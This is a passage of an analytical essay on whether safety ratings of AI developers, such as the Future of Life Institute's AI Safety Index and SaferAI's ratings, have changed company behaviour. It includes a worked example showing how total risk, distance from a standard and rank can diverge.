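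Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and the edition a year later. Six improved, and the average for all seven rose from 1.40 to 1.47. OpenAI's grade for existential safety went from F to D+. The index may not have caused these gains, because the institute changed some indicators and graders between editions, and new laws gave companies other reasons to publish fuller frameworks. The seventh company, xAI, fell from 1.23 to 0.65 and, for the first time since the index began, didn't return the institute's survey, so a bad rating doesn't always make a company more cooperative.

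Ratings seem to have done little to protect the most demanding promises. The institute's graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, but they still ranked Anthropic first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

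SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024. In 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed the draft version's capability thresholds, some of which Grok 4 had exceeded. Google DeepMind made several of its thresholds less precise. SaferAI lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria, but only after they had made the changes. The companies might have retreated further if nobody had been rating them, but there is no way to tell from the record.

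This evidence gives some support to the view that ratings encourage companies to disclose more. It gives much less support to the hope that ratings will make a company accept a limit that hurts its business, which would matter most in a race. The critics also lack evidence, because nobody has shown that a good rating led an investor or engineer to join the race.

Researchers could learn more from the institute's recommendations. Each edition lists changes that each company should make. Researchers could count how many a company carries out before the next edition, and compare them with similar changes that nobody recommended. Leaving out changes that a new law required would remove the most obvious other explanation for why the company made them.

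### Three measures of progress

People could judge a developer's advance in at least three ways: by how it changes the total risk, by whether the developer has moved closer to an absolute standard, or by whether the developer's rank has improved.

A developer can become safer while increasing the overall risk. Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the standard is a risk of no more than 5%. A improves its safeguards and releases a much stronger model, and its own risk falls from 10% to 8%. B cuts its testing short to catch up, and its risk rises from 20% to 26%. If they remain equally likely to be first, the overall risk rises from 15% to 17%, and both developers still exceed the standard.

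| Measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 15% | 17% | Worse |
| A's distance from the standard | 5 points | 3 points | Better |
| A's rank | First | First | No change |

The leading developer's rating can also worsen while total risk falls. If A's risk had risen from 10% to 12% while B's fell from 20% to 11%, A would have moved away from the standard and dropped to second place, but the total risk would have fallen to 11.5%.

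Whether a developer does net harm in the narrow sense depends on the total risk, which people can only estimate. Distance from a standard is easier for a regulator to use, provided the standard consists of things an inspector can check, such as whether an intruder could steal the model. A regulator that measured this distance for both A and B would also have noticed that B was getting worse.

Knowing which developer has the better safety rating is enough for some decisions. A hospital that will buy an AI subscription anyway can reasonably choose the better-rated company, since its choice mostly moves money from one developer to another. An investor deciding whether to put new money into that company also has to consider where the money would otherwise go and how the company's rivals will respond.
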